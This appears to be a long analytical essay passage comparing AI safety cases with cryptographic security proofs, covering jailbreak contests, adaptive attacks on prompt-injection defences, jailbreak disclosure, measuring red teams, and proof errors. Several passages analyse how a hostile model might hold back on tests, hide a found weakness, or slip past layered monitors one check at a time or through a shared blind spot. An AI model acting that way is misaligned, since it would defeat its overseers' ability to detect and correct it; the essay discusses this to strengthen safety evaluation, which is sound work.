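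The same researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat every defence they faced. In a comparison on a smaller set of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Contestants won one challenge even though no more than 2.4% of submissions worked against any one of six defended models. A developer who reported the average success rate would have called that defence about 99% effective.

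These studies have limits as evidence. The researchers chose defences to illustrate a range of ideas, not at random, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources an attack would need. Carlini worked on all three studies and Tramèr on the last two, so the results may partly reflect unusual skill, but a worst-case argument has to cover unusually skilled attackers. If the record justifies $q = 0.9$ for a new defence of a familiar kind, there is still a 47% chance that a weakness exists after a red team that typically finds nine weaknesses out of ten reports none. Lowering that chance to 5% would take a team with $d$ above 0.99.

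Not every defence has failed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of Progent, which restricts an AI agent's actions from outside the model. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time, and one adapted to Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The researchers call the contrast with other defences suggestive rather than conclusive. The 2.6% result also suggests that somebody could design a better attack, because an attacker who knows about the defence can always use the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as well, except by chance. Athalye and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, since something is wrong with an attack if giving the attacker more power lowers its success rate.

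A test can also mislead even when the attack is strong enough. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) changed only the text available to the defence during scoring, keeping the attack, prompts, defence and judge the same. Depending on that choice, the defence had a significant benefit in three of four cases or in none. A better red team would not have noticed the problem, so a reviewer should also check that the defence had access to the same information in the test as it will in use.

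Improvement on a developer's own test set deserves similar caution. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase shows progress against attacks OpenAI already has, but Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero failure rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

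In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Carlini said that people had written more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples in ten years and made very limited progress. He described a defence published at a top security conference. The designers' attack had raised the classifier's accuracy from 92% to nearly 100%, which should have alarmed them because an attack is supposed to lower accuracy. When Carlini changed one character of the test code, accuracy fell to 5%.

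He finds language models more worrying than image models, even if they turn out to be easier to defend. He could tell within two days whether an image defence works, because the goal is precise and a computer can search for attacks efficiently. He thinks nobody knows how to do this reliably for language models. He advised avoiding any safety problem that requires solving adversarial examples. A developer who follows this advice would look for a safety argument that holds even if some input fools the model or its monitor.

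### What AI developers can copy from public cryptanalysis

Cryptographers can't prove that factoring is hard, so, like AI developers, they rely on failed attacks as evidence of security. Their failed attacks are stronger evidence than a red team's because anyone can try, the attempts continue for years, and success brings rewards. AI developers could copy much of this.

Anthropic already rewards people who find universal jailbreaks, through a continuing bounty programme. For an earlier contest, it reported 183 active participants and an estimated 3,000 hours or more of work over two months, so readers can at least judge the effort. It also published the winning condition: a detailed answer to all ten forbidden questions. This matters because someone who got nine answers had not found a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition but would have by FAR.AI's 75% threshold, and a criminal might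 need only one answer.

Developers have made less progress on openness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, complain that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way for outsiders to report jailbreaks. (Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers.) Both companies' programmes for chemical and biological risks require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The companies grade the severity of each report themselves, by criteria they don't publish, even though a high grade hurts their reputation. Barton-Cooper once sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

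The confidentiality agreements are a serious problem for someone reading a safety case. If nobody outside has published a break, the reader can't tell whether nobody found one or whether the people who did had agreed not to mention it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose published grading criteria, programmes that run all year, and agreements that let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix. They would also like an independent body to receive and grade reports, as the CERT Coordination Center has done for software flaws since 1988. None of these changes needs new technology. Anthropic's newer scheme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 pays nothing, but it already accepts reports from anyone without a confidentiality agreement and allows publication once the two sides have agreed on timing.

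The years of attack that a cipher faces are much harder to reproduce for an AI system. AES has faced attack for a quarter of a century, whereas OpenAI had a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol within months. A cipher with a serious break usually drops out of a contest, but an AI developer patches the safeguard and continues. This further shortens the system's record of withstanding attack, because nobody has yet attacked the patched version. When testers have found a weakness in every round, as UK AISI did with GPT-5.6, it is reasonable to expect them to find another in the next round.

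An AI developer also can't judge a claimed jailbreak as clearly as a mathematician can judge a claimed factorisation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A precise definition of a successful attack would settle some such disputes but not all, because people disagree about which answers are harmful. Cryptographers traditionally publish successful attacks in full so that others can build on them, but doing this for attacks on an AI system would give criminals a working tool until the developer had a fix.

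When the adversary is the model itself, a bounty attracts the wrong attackers. It shows what clever people can do in their spare time, which may be quite different from what the model could do.

### Measuring the red team

A developer can at least find out how good its red team is. The easiest check is to switch the safeguard off and have the team try to cause the harm. If the team fails even then, its failure with the safeguard on is no evidence that the safeguard works. FAR.AI's candidates pass a similar check, since they broke two of the four models.

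A more informative method, which software testers call error seeding, is to plant weaknesses on purpose and count how many the team finds. The team must not know which weaknesses are planted. Suppose the developer plants 10 and the team finds 9 of them, along with 18 real ones. The team seems to find 90% of what is there, so the number of real weaknesses is about

$$\frac{18}{9/10} = 20,$$

and about two remain. With so few planted weaknesses the estimate is rough. Finding 9 out of 10 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 55%, which would mean about 32 real weaknesses and 14 still to find. If the developer planted 100 and the team found 90, the range would narrow to between 19 and 22.

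The same idea applies to other parts of a test, such as the judge that scores the attacks. FAR.AI used an AI judge to decide whether each attack had worked, and had five experts label 600 responses to check it. The experts identified 246 real jailbreaks, of which the judge had missed 58, or 24%. In biology it had missed 20 out of 60. If that rate held in the main test, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average and would usually fall short of the 75% needed to count as universal. Biology was also the only field where FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in any of the four models. FAR.AI argues that the judge's misses don't change the ranking of the models. That is probably true, but a safety case needs more than a ranking. The sample also contained no real jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models, so nobody has measured how often the judge misses jailbreaks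 of those models.

The estimate of 20 weaknesses is reliable only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the system has 30 real weaknesses. Twenty are ordinary, and the team finds 90% of them. The other ten are too subtle for anyone on the team to find. The team reports 18 and the calculation gives 20, so the developer expects two undiscovered weaknesses when there are twelve. Planting 1,000 ordinary weaknesses instead of 10 would make the estimate look more precise, but it would still be wrong.

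This is likely to happen when the model is more capable than the red team, because people can plant only weaknesses they can think of. A more capable model may look in places that neither the planters nor the testers considered. If human experts had planted flaws in the HAWK contest, other experts would presumably have found most of them, and that high score would have suggested that the scheme had few other flaws. Yet Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that two years of expert review had missed.

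Developers can reduce the problem by planting harder weaknesses. Real ones that took specialists a long time to discover are better than invented ones, provided the red team hasn't read about them. A developer could also use the model itself, or a copy of it, as the red team, which in principle closes the gap in ability. But a hostile model has a reason to hold back, and if it reports nine planted weaknesses and hides a tenth, the developer can't tell that it found the tenth. Security researchers face a similar difficulty, because malicious software often checks whether it is running on an analyst's test machine and behaves harmlessly if it is (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025, *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*).

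Reporting detection rates by difficulty would be more useful than reporting a single figure. Suppose a team finds 19 of 20 weaknesses that a specialist could discover in a day, 12 of 20 that would take a week, and 3 of 20 that would take a month. If the team then reports finding no weaknesses in a system, that is good evidence that the system would withstand a model that searches about as well as a specialist with a day to spend. For a model that can do a month's worth of searching, the detection rate $d$ is only about 0.15, so the same report should barely increase anyone's confidence in the system.

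## Finding errors in the argument itself

Even when every premise of an argument is true, its conclusion may not follow. Such errors occur even in cryptography, where the arguments are mathematical proofs that other specialists review before publication. Koblitz and Menezes list ten prominent security proofs, all for schemes of practical importance, in which someone later found an error. Seven of them had appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. Going by the publication dates, six of the ten errors lasted at least seven years, and the longest lasted eleven. Koblitz and Menezes also list dozens of less prominent cases. These examples don't give an error rate, since nobody has checked a random sample of security proofs.

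### How accepted proofs failed

OAEP pads a message with random data before it is encrypted with RSA. Bellare and Rogaway published it in 1994 with a proof, and industry standards adopted it. People took the proof to cover an attacker who wants to read one target ciphertext and can have any other ciphertext decrypted. Like the inverter in the Full Domain Hash proof, the reduction has to stand in for the honest party without the secret key, so it decrypts by using the attacker's requests for hash values. OAEP builds each ciphertext from a message, a block of zeros, a random number and some hashes, and the recipient rejects any ciphertext that decrypts without the zeros. An attacker who makes a valid ciphertext from scratch has to request the hashes that go into it, and the reduction can work out the message from those requests. If the attacker hasn't requested those hashes, the zeros will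 almost certainly be missing, so the reduction can safely reject the ciphertext.

This reasoning holds only until the attacker sees the target ciphertext, which somebody else made using hashes that the attacker never requested. If the attacker can alter it into a second valid ciphertext that reuses the same random number, the real recipient will decrypt the result but the reduction will reject it, and the proof fails. This flaw went unnoticed for seven years, until Shoup described in 2001 a hypothetical encryption function that is as hard to invert as the proof required but allows this alteration. The attacker flips a few bits of the hidden message, has the altered ciphertext decrypted, and flips the bits back to recover the original message. Other cryptographers soon proved that OAEP is secure with RSA in particular, but they needed a different argument and got a larger tightness gap.

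The security proof for GCM, which encrypts much of the traffic on the web, also had an error that could be repaired. In 2012, eight years after the designers published the proof, Iwata, Ohashi and Minematsu showed that a step about how often two internal counters collide was false. They then proved a weaker bound with an extra factor of about four million, which later work reduced to 32.

OCB2, a scheme that both encrypts and authenticates messages, dates from 2004 and became an international standard in 2009, but its security proof contained an error. The proof relied on a theorem about a component with two modes of use. The theorem applies only if the two modes are never used with the same label, and an attacker can make OCB2 break this condition. Researchers noticed the error in 2018 and soon found practical attacks, in which an attacker who gets one chosen message encrypted can forge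 another.

Menezes found errors in the proof of HMQV in 2007, two years after its publication. (This is the key agreement protocol from which Krawczyk removed a check that his proof seemed not to need.)

One of the less prominent errors was in the security proof for RSA signature screening, which checks a whole batch of signatures at once. Screening multiplies the signatures together, raises the product to the power $e$, and compares the result with the product of the hashes. The proof tacitly assumed that all the messages in the batch are different, though the security definition didn't require this. A small example shows the attack that follows. Take $N = 33$ and $e = 3$ again, and suppose Alice has signed a message with hash 31, so her signature is 4. An attacker wants to add a message with hash 2 that she never signed. He changes her signature to $4 \times 2 = 8$ and adds three copies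 of the new message, each with the "signature" 1. The signatures multiply to 8, whose cube leaves remainder 17. The hashes multiply to $31 \times 2^3 = 248$, which also leaves remainder 17, so the batch passes.

Koblitz and Menezes distinguish four things that an error in a proof can mean:

1. Someone can repair the proof, or find another proof of the same result, perhaps after a small change to the scheme.
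2. Only a weaker result is true, as with GCM.
3. Nobody can find a satisfactory proof, but a convincing informal argument rules out the same attacks.
4. The scheme is open to a realistic attack, as with OCB2.

When an error is first found, nobody knows which of the four kinds it is. Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming it is the last kind until someone shows otherwise. They also object to colleagues who call proofs essential and then treat errors in them as minor. In 2012, a company that relied on GCM because of its proof lost that reason for confidence until the proof was repaired, even though attackers could do nothing new.

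Reviewers missed these errors partly because cryptographers publish mostly at conferences with strict deadlines, so they write and review in a hurry. The proofs usually go into an appendix that reviewers don't have to read, and checking them carefully earns much less prestige than writing another paper. The volume of work has also grown, from fewer than four papers a week on the field's main preprint archive in 2002 to about 24 a week in 2018. Bellare and Rogaway themselves called many proofs in cryptography "essentially unverifiable". But one researcher, Mridul Nandi, has found errors in more than ten published proofs with various co-authors, which suggests that anyone with enough skill and patience could find many of them.

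### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Computers can do the tedious part of checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the writer states the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. A small program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel would have rejected any proof that applied the theorem behind OCB2 outside its conditions.

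A kernel can't check whether the formal model matches reality, though. TLS 1.3 has an option that lets two computers recognise each other by a secret key they already share. By 2018 this option had a machine-checked proof, an automated analysis and proofs by hand, but in March 2019 Drucker and Gueron found an attack on it. Suppose Alice's computer uses the same key both to start connections to Bob's computer and to answer connections from it. An attacker can send her computer's opening message straight back, so that it connects to itself while Alice thinks she has reached Bob. If she asks whether Bob has stored a backup of her files, for instance, her own machine may answer yes. The analyses had left out the case where one computer uses the same key in both roles.

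A machine-checked theorem can also be weaker than people think. In 2006 researchers announced that a computer had essentially reconstructed the security proof for Full Domain Hash. Koblitz compared the two proofs and found that the computer's version contained no reduction, only a formal version of an intuitive argument.

AI has since made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Safety arguments will probably cite more such proofs, so a reviewer needs to know what can still be wrong with them.

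The formal statement may not be what the author meant. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that a machine-checked proof establishes that the statement follows from the axioms, but someone still has to compare the statement with the author's claim. For example, a proof assistant may set the minimum of an empty set to 0 by default. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes a cryptographer who used an AI system to formalise a paper about measuring the strength of cipher components. The work exposed a gap in the paper, which took minima over sets that can be empty. A careless formalisation might have hidden the gap by treating those minima as 0.

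A proof's axioms may be false. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI agent claimed success on 97.1% of the conditions it had to prove about a library. A manual audit found that 11 of the "proofs" rested on axioms the agent had invented, 10 of which were false for some inputs.

The checking software may contain errors too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), AI agents built the checkers themselves, and four of six independent reviews found faults in their work, although the automatic validator had reported complete success every time. In one case, two parts of the software read a specially written symbol differently, so the software certified a false result. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) audits AI-written proofs in a separate process that the agents that wrote them can't tamper with, but nobody has formally verified that audit either.

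*ProofVMM* (2026) discusses the proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which is about 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read them all, because the hypothesis has a short statement that mathematicians have known for over a century. People can check that statement and the definitions it uses, and let Lean's kernel check the rest. The statement of a security theorem is harder to check because it is much longer and less familiar. It includes the system, the adversary's powers and the condition for winning. For a general AI system, it would also have to include Villa and colleagues' test of acceptable responses, which no algorithm can compute.

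### AI systems as proof auditors

Cryptographers write proofs faster than they can check them by hand, as *ShannonProver* (2026) notes, and turning a proof into machine-checkable form is exacting work. It is quicker to have an AI model read the ordinary proof and look for mistakes. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) doubts that language models will break established ciphers but expects them to find errors in security proofs.

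AI models have already found some serious errors. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a new kind of SNARG, a very short proof that a computation is correct, whose security rested only on a well-studied problem. It would have been a breakthrough, but they had to withdraw the claim within days because a Google model had found a gap in their argument. They and David Woodruff describe the episode in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026).

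The construction compresses a long proof $\pi$ into a digest $S_r(\pi)$, using random bits $r$. The paper's definition required that two proofs $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that agree on a certain part always have the same digest:

$$S_r(\pi) = S_r(\pi') \quad \text{for every } r.$$

The construction achieved this only for nearly every $r$, but the security proof relied on it holding for every $r$, so the proof failed. An $r$ picked at random will almost never be an exception, but an adversary can search for one and use it to prove a false statement.

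The researchers had told the model to write a critical review, check its own criticisms, revise the review and repeat the process, because simply asking a model to check a proof often leads to superficial reviews or invented errors. Two outside cryptographers confirmed the gap, and Guan and Yogev kept the parts of the paper that the gap didn't affect. The model had also raised less relevant points. In *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, zkSecurity asks how often the method raises false alarms and whether it works on a large sample of papers, which a single success can't show.

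A model that reports a flaw in an older scheme may only be repeating something from its training data. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which asks language models to break published algorithms with real weaknesses, instructs them to work from first principles rather than try to recall a solution. Recall is hardly a concern for the SNARG paper, which was only days old.

*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) reports a broader search, in which AI agents generated and tested ideas for attacks and a researcher judged the ones that survived. Eight published constructions failed to do what their papers claimed. One was a commitment scheme, in which a sender fixes a message now, reveals it later and shouldn't be able to change it in between. The rule for checking the revealed message let the sender choose a multiplier and didn't exclude zero. With a multiplier of zero, the equation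 being checked becomes $0 = 0$, so any message the sender reveals will pass.

All eight failures were in the argument built on the hardness assumption. The underlying problem may have been as hard as everyone thought, but the attacker didn't have to solve it, so someone who examined only the assumptions would have missed all eight.

Olejnik, who developed the method with Naskrecki, has no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics. In *AI grinding*, he writes that another paper, on computing with encrypted data, failed the day he began examining it, in the same month it was published. The scheme hides its secret key with random noise, but a later step removes the noise for a family of permitted settings. He found that ideas came easily and the hard part was discarding the bad ones.

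A reported attack is easier to check than a reported gap in reasoning, because someone can run the attack. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?*, point out that an AI agent looking for software bugs gets quick confirmation when the program crashes, whereas only expert judgement can confirm a flaw in a proof. Their auditing system, A0, records that judgement in three documents. One guides the search for flaws, one lists the known flaws in each practice case, and one sets out how much credit a finding earns. When A0 raises a point that the documents don't cover, experts decide whether it is right and revise the documents. The system can learn from these documents, but it mostly learns to find the kinds of flaws that experts already recognise. Testing red teams on planted weaknesses has the same drawback.

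An AI audit that finds nothing is weak evidence unless someone has measured how much such audits miss. In *From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (2026), AI reviewers examined a hardware design for post-quantum cryptography that lacked two necessary checks. With a plain request, three of six review sessions found one missing check and one found the other. With a more detailed prompt, all six sessions found both, but that prompt pointed to the faulty parts. If a single review has a one-in-six chance of finding a flaw, 17 independent reviews are needed for a 95% chance of finding it. Repeated runs of one model are unlikely to be independent, so the real number is probably higher.

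### Checking the steps of an AI safety case

Most steps in an AI safety case are too informal for a kernel to check. A typical step is that the model failed certain tests, so it can't carry out the attack. Assurance 2.0 calls such a step valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are also true.

The example isn't valid as it stands, since a model capable of the attack might still fail the tests. A developer can make it valid by adding the side-claim that any model able to carry out the attack would have passed. Validity alone means little, because any step becomes valid once its author adds "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". But adding the side-claim puts the doubtful part into a sentence that people can dispute.

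Reviewers can test whether the argument is sound by raising defeaters, which are doubts about its claims. One defeater might be that the model recognised the test and held back. The developer could answer that a monitor read the model's written reasoning and found no sign of this. A reviewer could then challenge that answer on the grounds that the written reasoning may leave out what drove the behaviour. A claim counts as unsupported until someone resolves the doubt about it. This rule resembles Koblitz and Menezes's advice to assume the worst about an error in a proof, but it covers only doubts that someone has thought of and was willing to raise.

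Feakins and colleagues complain that some AI safety cases leave out the argument. In Goemans and colleagues' cyber template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is supported directly by evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. Yet *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), one of the papers that proposed the method to AI developers, requires a safety case to explain why its evidence is relevant and sufficient.

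They also question the reason for using safety cases at all. Advocates cite the record of safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but that record does little to support AI safety cases if they drop the techniques those industries rely on. Goldreich made the same complaint about engineers who change a scheme and still cite its proof. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

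Their remedy starts with a log of hazards. The developer eliminates or reduces each hazard and names someone responsible for accepting the remaining risk. A diagram then connects the overall safety claim to the measures the developer takes before, during and after release. In their worked example, the top claim is that a frontier AI system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by addressing two hazards: deceptive alignment (when a model only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

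The example is only an illustration, but its argument isn't valid. The top claim follows only if no other hazard could cause a catastrophe, so the diagram would need a side-claim that none could. That claim is hard to defend for a general-purpose system. A record of careful decisions throughout development is useful evidence, but someone still has to argue that this care made the system safe.

### Whether anyone can check an informal step

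Checking a formal proof is a mechanical task with a definite end, and no new fact can make a valid proof invalid. But a new fact can undermine an informal step. For example, "The model failed the tests, so it lacks the ability" may look reasonable until someone learns that the model detected that it was being tested, which nobody could discover by rereading the sentence. People checking an informal step can therefore only look for reasons why it might fail and judge whether they have looked hard enough.

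Part of the work does resemble proof-checking, though. A reviewer can check whether each side-claim is written down, whether terms keep their meaning, and whether one part of the argument establishes what another part relies on. The SNARG paper failed the last of these checks. A safety case would fail it in the same way if its conclusion required a monitor that examines every action but its evidence came from one that examines nearly every action. A hostile model would look for the unexamined actions, just as an adversary would search for the bad values of $r$. An AI auditor could look for mismatches like this without judging whether the tests were any good.

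For the steps that require judgement, a developer can at least measure how well reviewers catch errors. It could give them altered copies of a safety case, with changes such as "every" replaced by "nearly every" or a side-claim deleted, and count how many they notice. Some of the changes should be deletions, because the AI reviewers of the hardware design most often failed to notice that a check was missing.

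## Working out how much safety the numbers leave

An argument can be correct and still guarantee very little safety once someone puts real numbers into it. The Full Domain Hash theorem contains a multiplier that weakens its conclusion. AI safety arguments have multipliers too, but people seldom write them down.

### The tightness gap

Suppose an adversary breaks a scheme in time $T$ with probability $\varepsilon$, and a reduction uses that adversary to solve the hard problem in time $T'$ with probability $\varepsilon'$. Someone who repeats an attack until it works spends about $T/\varepsilon$ steps in total. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as

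$$\frac{T'\varepsilon}{T\varepsilon'} = \frac{T'/\varepsilon'}{T/\varepsilon},$$

which is the cost of solving the hard problem through the reduction, divided by the cost of breaking the scheme. If the gap is close to 1, the scheme is about as hard to break as the problem is to solve. If the gap is $2^{40}$, then for all the proof shows, breaking the scheme could be a trillion times easier.

In the original Full Domain Hash proof, the reduction bets on which message the forger will choose, so it loses a factor roughly equal to the number of hashes the forger computes. Suppose inverting RSA costs $2^{112}$ steps and the forger may compute $2^{60}$ hashes. The proof then guarantees only that a forgery costs

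$$2^{112} / 2^{60} = 2^{52}$$

steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in 52 days. Even that flatters the proof. A forger who computes $2^{60}$ hashes has already spent at least $2^{60}$ steps, so for this forger the theorem adds nothing.

Coron's *On the Exact Security of Full Domain Hash* (2000) reduced the loss without changing the scheme. Its inverter plants the target $y$ in many hash values instead of one. For each new message it picks a random $r$ and usually returns $r^e \bmod N$, as before, so that it can sign the message if asked. Occasionally it returns $y \cdot r^e \bmod N$ instead. It can't sign that message, but if the forger does, dividing the forged signature by $r$ gives the answer. In the toy numbers ($N = 33$, $e = 3$, target 31), the inverter might pick $r = 2$ and return $31 \cdot 2^3 \bmod 33 = 17$. The forged signature must then be 8, and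 dividing it by 2 gives 4, whose cube leaves remainder 31.

The inverter succeeds only if all the forger's signature requests fall on ordinary messages and the forgery falls on a planted one. It is most likely to succeed when it plants the target in about one of every $q_{sig}$ hash values, where $q_{sig}$ is the number of signatures the forger may request. It then loses a factor of about $2.7 \, q_{sig}$, however many hashes the forger computes. With $2^{30}$ signatures, the guarantee rises to about $2^{82}$ steps, ignoring the 2.7, which would take the same computer about 150 million years. Coron points out that the signer can enforce this limit by refusing to sign more than $2^{30}$ messages, whereas only the forger's computing power limits the number of hashes.

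### When a loose proof signals an attack

Full Domain Hash was as secure before Coron's proof as after it, so part of the first gap came from the earlier proof rather than the scheme. Koblitz and Menezes list three other explanations for a large gap. A tight proof may exist under a stronger assumption. The scheme may have no tight proof but a convincing informal argument that it is safe. Or the gap may correspond to a real attack, and they advise taking that possibility seriously until someone rules it out.

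MQDSS, a signature scheme in NIST's post-quantum contest, had a loose security proof. Its designers knew this but ignored it when they chose the parameters. They aimed for 128 bits of security, meaning that a forgery should take about $2^{128}$ steps. *Forgery Attacks on MQDSSv2.0* (Kales and Zaverucha, 2019) described a forgery that takes about $2^{95}$ steps, fewer by a factor of more than eight billion.

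An MQDSS signature consists of 135 rounds. Each round has two challenges, the first with 31 possible values and the second with two, and a forger who guesses either one correctly gets through the round. The chance of that is

$$\frac{1}{31} + \frac{30}{31} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{16}{31},$$

and the chance of getting through all 135 rounds is about $2^{-129}$, which looks safe. But this calculation assumes that the forger starts again from nothing after each failure. In a signature scheme a hash function supplies the challenges, so the forger can retry in private, one stage at a time. It retries the first stage until it has guessed 41 of the 135 first challenges, keeps that result, and then retries only the second challenges of the other 94 rounds. The second stage takes about $2^{94}$ attempts and the first takes fewer. The forger adds the costs of the two stages, where the designers had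 in effect multiplied them.

Kales and Zaverucha tried the attack on a version with 40 rounds, and each forgery took a desktop computer between one and 12 minutes. The designers confirmed the attack the next day and acknowledged that it accounted for part of the looseness they had taken for an artefact of the proof. Using about 1.4 times as many rounds would restore the intended security.

A gap can also come from the number of targets. *Another look at tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2012) examines message authentication codes, the tags that let a receiver detect tampering. A simple reduction shows that a code that is secure for one user is also secure for $n$ users, but the reduction has to guess which user the attacker will defeat and so loses a factor of $n$. Koblitz and Menezes describe an attack that gains exactly this factor. Suppose about a million ($2^{20}$) users each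 have an 80-bit key. The attacker obtains every user's tag on the same message, then computes the tag that each trial key gives for that message. Each computed tag can be compared with all the real ones, so the attacker finds some user's key after about $2^{60}$ trials instead of $2^{80}$.

The attack stops working if each user adds a unique string to the message before computing the tag, because a trial tag can then match only one user's tag. The proof for the repaired scheme still has the same gap of $n$, so a reviewer can't tell from the size of the gap which version is weak.

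A reviewer can find the step where the proof loses the factor and check whether an adversary could exploit it. In both Full Domain Hash and the authentication code, the reduction guesses which of many targets the attacker will break, so the reviewer needs to know whether having many targets helps the attacker. With RSA it helps very little. Coron's inverter can turn one target into a billion random-looking ones by multiplying it by random numbers, so a forger who could solve one out of a billion could solve any given one. Nobody can disguise a secret key in this way, and having many targets does help an attacker against the authentication code.

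If nobody can rule out an attack, the designer can compensate with larger parameters, though this may require much more computation. If a 1,024-bit RSA key takes $2^{80}$ steps to break, the original Full Domain Hash proof guarantees only that breaking the signature scheme takes $2^{20}$ steps. For the proof to guarantee $2^{80}$ steps, the key would need at least 4,000 bits, a recommendation that Koblitz and Menezes say no one would take seriously.

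### Two disputed numbers

Some gaps are so large that they leave no guarantee. Many schemes meant to resist quantum computers rely on a problem called Learning With Errors. Oded Regev showed in 2005 that this problem is at least as hard as an older problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2016), in *Another Look at Tightness II*, calculated that for one reasonable choice of parameters the gap is about $2^{504}$. Regev's reduction would guarantee something only if solving the older problem took well over $2^{504}$ steps.

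Gärtner (2023), in *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions*, designed a scheme that actually gets its security from the reduction. It needs about 35,800 dimensions for 128 bits of security, whereas typical schemes use about 1,000 and aim for 256 bits. Designers of typical schemes choose parameters by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, so this gap doesn't show that their schemes are insecure. Supporters of the reduction value it as a sign that the design has no fundamental flaw, which is also what Damgård values in loose reductions. Gärtner doubts that this is a strong argument when the parameters in use are so far from those the reduction covers.

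The dispute about NMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function, is over what a security proof assumes. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for NMAC and concluded that with the hash function SHA-1 it was secure up to about $2^{60}$ queries. Koblitz and Menezes reply that the proof supports $2^{30}$ at most, about a billion times fewer. Bellare's reduction uses a particular pair of messages that must exist but nobody knows how to find. If a reduction may use information that nobody can find, the hardness assumption must also hold against attackers who have such information. Bellare had considered only attacks that people can carry out.

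An attacker who had information that no one can find could do better by a simple method. Some input makes the fifth bit of the function's output 1 for more of the possible keys than any other input does. An attacker who somehow knew that input could check the fifth bit to tell the function from a random one more often than chance allows. Bellare answered that proofs of this kind had always worked this way and that he had expected readers to know it. Koblitz and Menezes don't claim that anyone can break NMAC with $2^{30}$ queries, but the proof didn't guarantee the limit of $2^{60}$ that an engineer might have relied on.

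### Many attempts and many copies

In an AI safety argument, the corresponding gap lies between what someone measured and what the adversary will face. Suppose three checks examine everything a model does, and each misses 5% of harmful actions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same action with probability

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

which is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

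$$1 - (1 - 0.000125)^{10{,}000} \approx 71\%.$$

This assumes that the adversary can carry on after a check catches it. If the developer permanently shuts the model down at the first detection, the adversary succeeds only if its first attempt gets through, so its chance stays at 0.0125% however many attempts it had planned. In this example, the shutdown reduces the risk by a factor of more than 5,000. If staff are used to false alarms and dismiss nine out of ten genuine detections, the adversary's chance rises to about 0.125%. A safety case that describes its checks but not the response to an alarm leaves out much of the risk calculation.

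The figure of one in 8,000 also holds only if the adversary has to pass all three checks in the same attempt, which would take it 8,000 attempts on average. If it can pass one check, keep the result and move on to the next, as the MQDSS forger did, it needs about 20 attempts per check, or 60 in total. So a reviewer should ask whether failing the third check sends the adversary back to the first.

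Running many copies of a model multiplies the chances for something to go wrong. Suppose a developer correctly shows that one copy has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious failure on any given day. Ten thousand copies running for a year add up to 3.65 million days of operation. If failures are independent across copies and days, the chance of at least one serious failure that year could be as high as 97%.

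Copies may also give an adversary the same advantage as the attacker on a million keys, because work against one target can count against all of them. If the copies all run behind the same safeguards and can share information, they can all use a weakness that one of them finds.

### Safeguards that fail together

The three checks may not fail independently. Suppose they share a blind spot that covers 1% of harmful actions. Each check still misses 5% overall, so testing the checks one at a time gives the same results as before. But about 100 of 10,000 random attempts now get past all three checks, instead of one or two, and an adversary who knows the blind spot needs only one attempt.

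Engineers once hoped to make software extremely reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately but used the same specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

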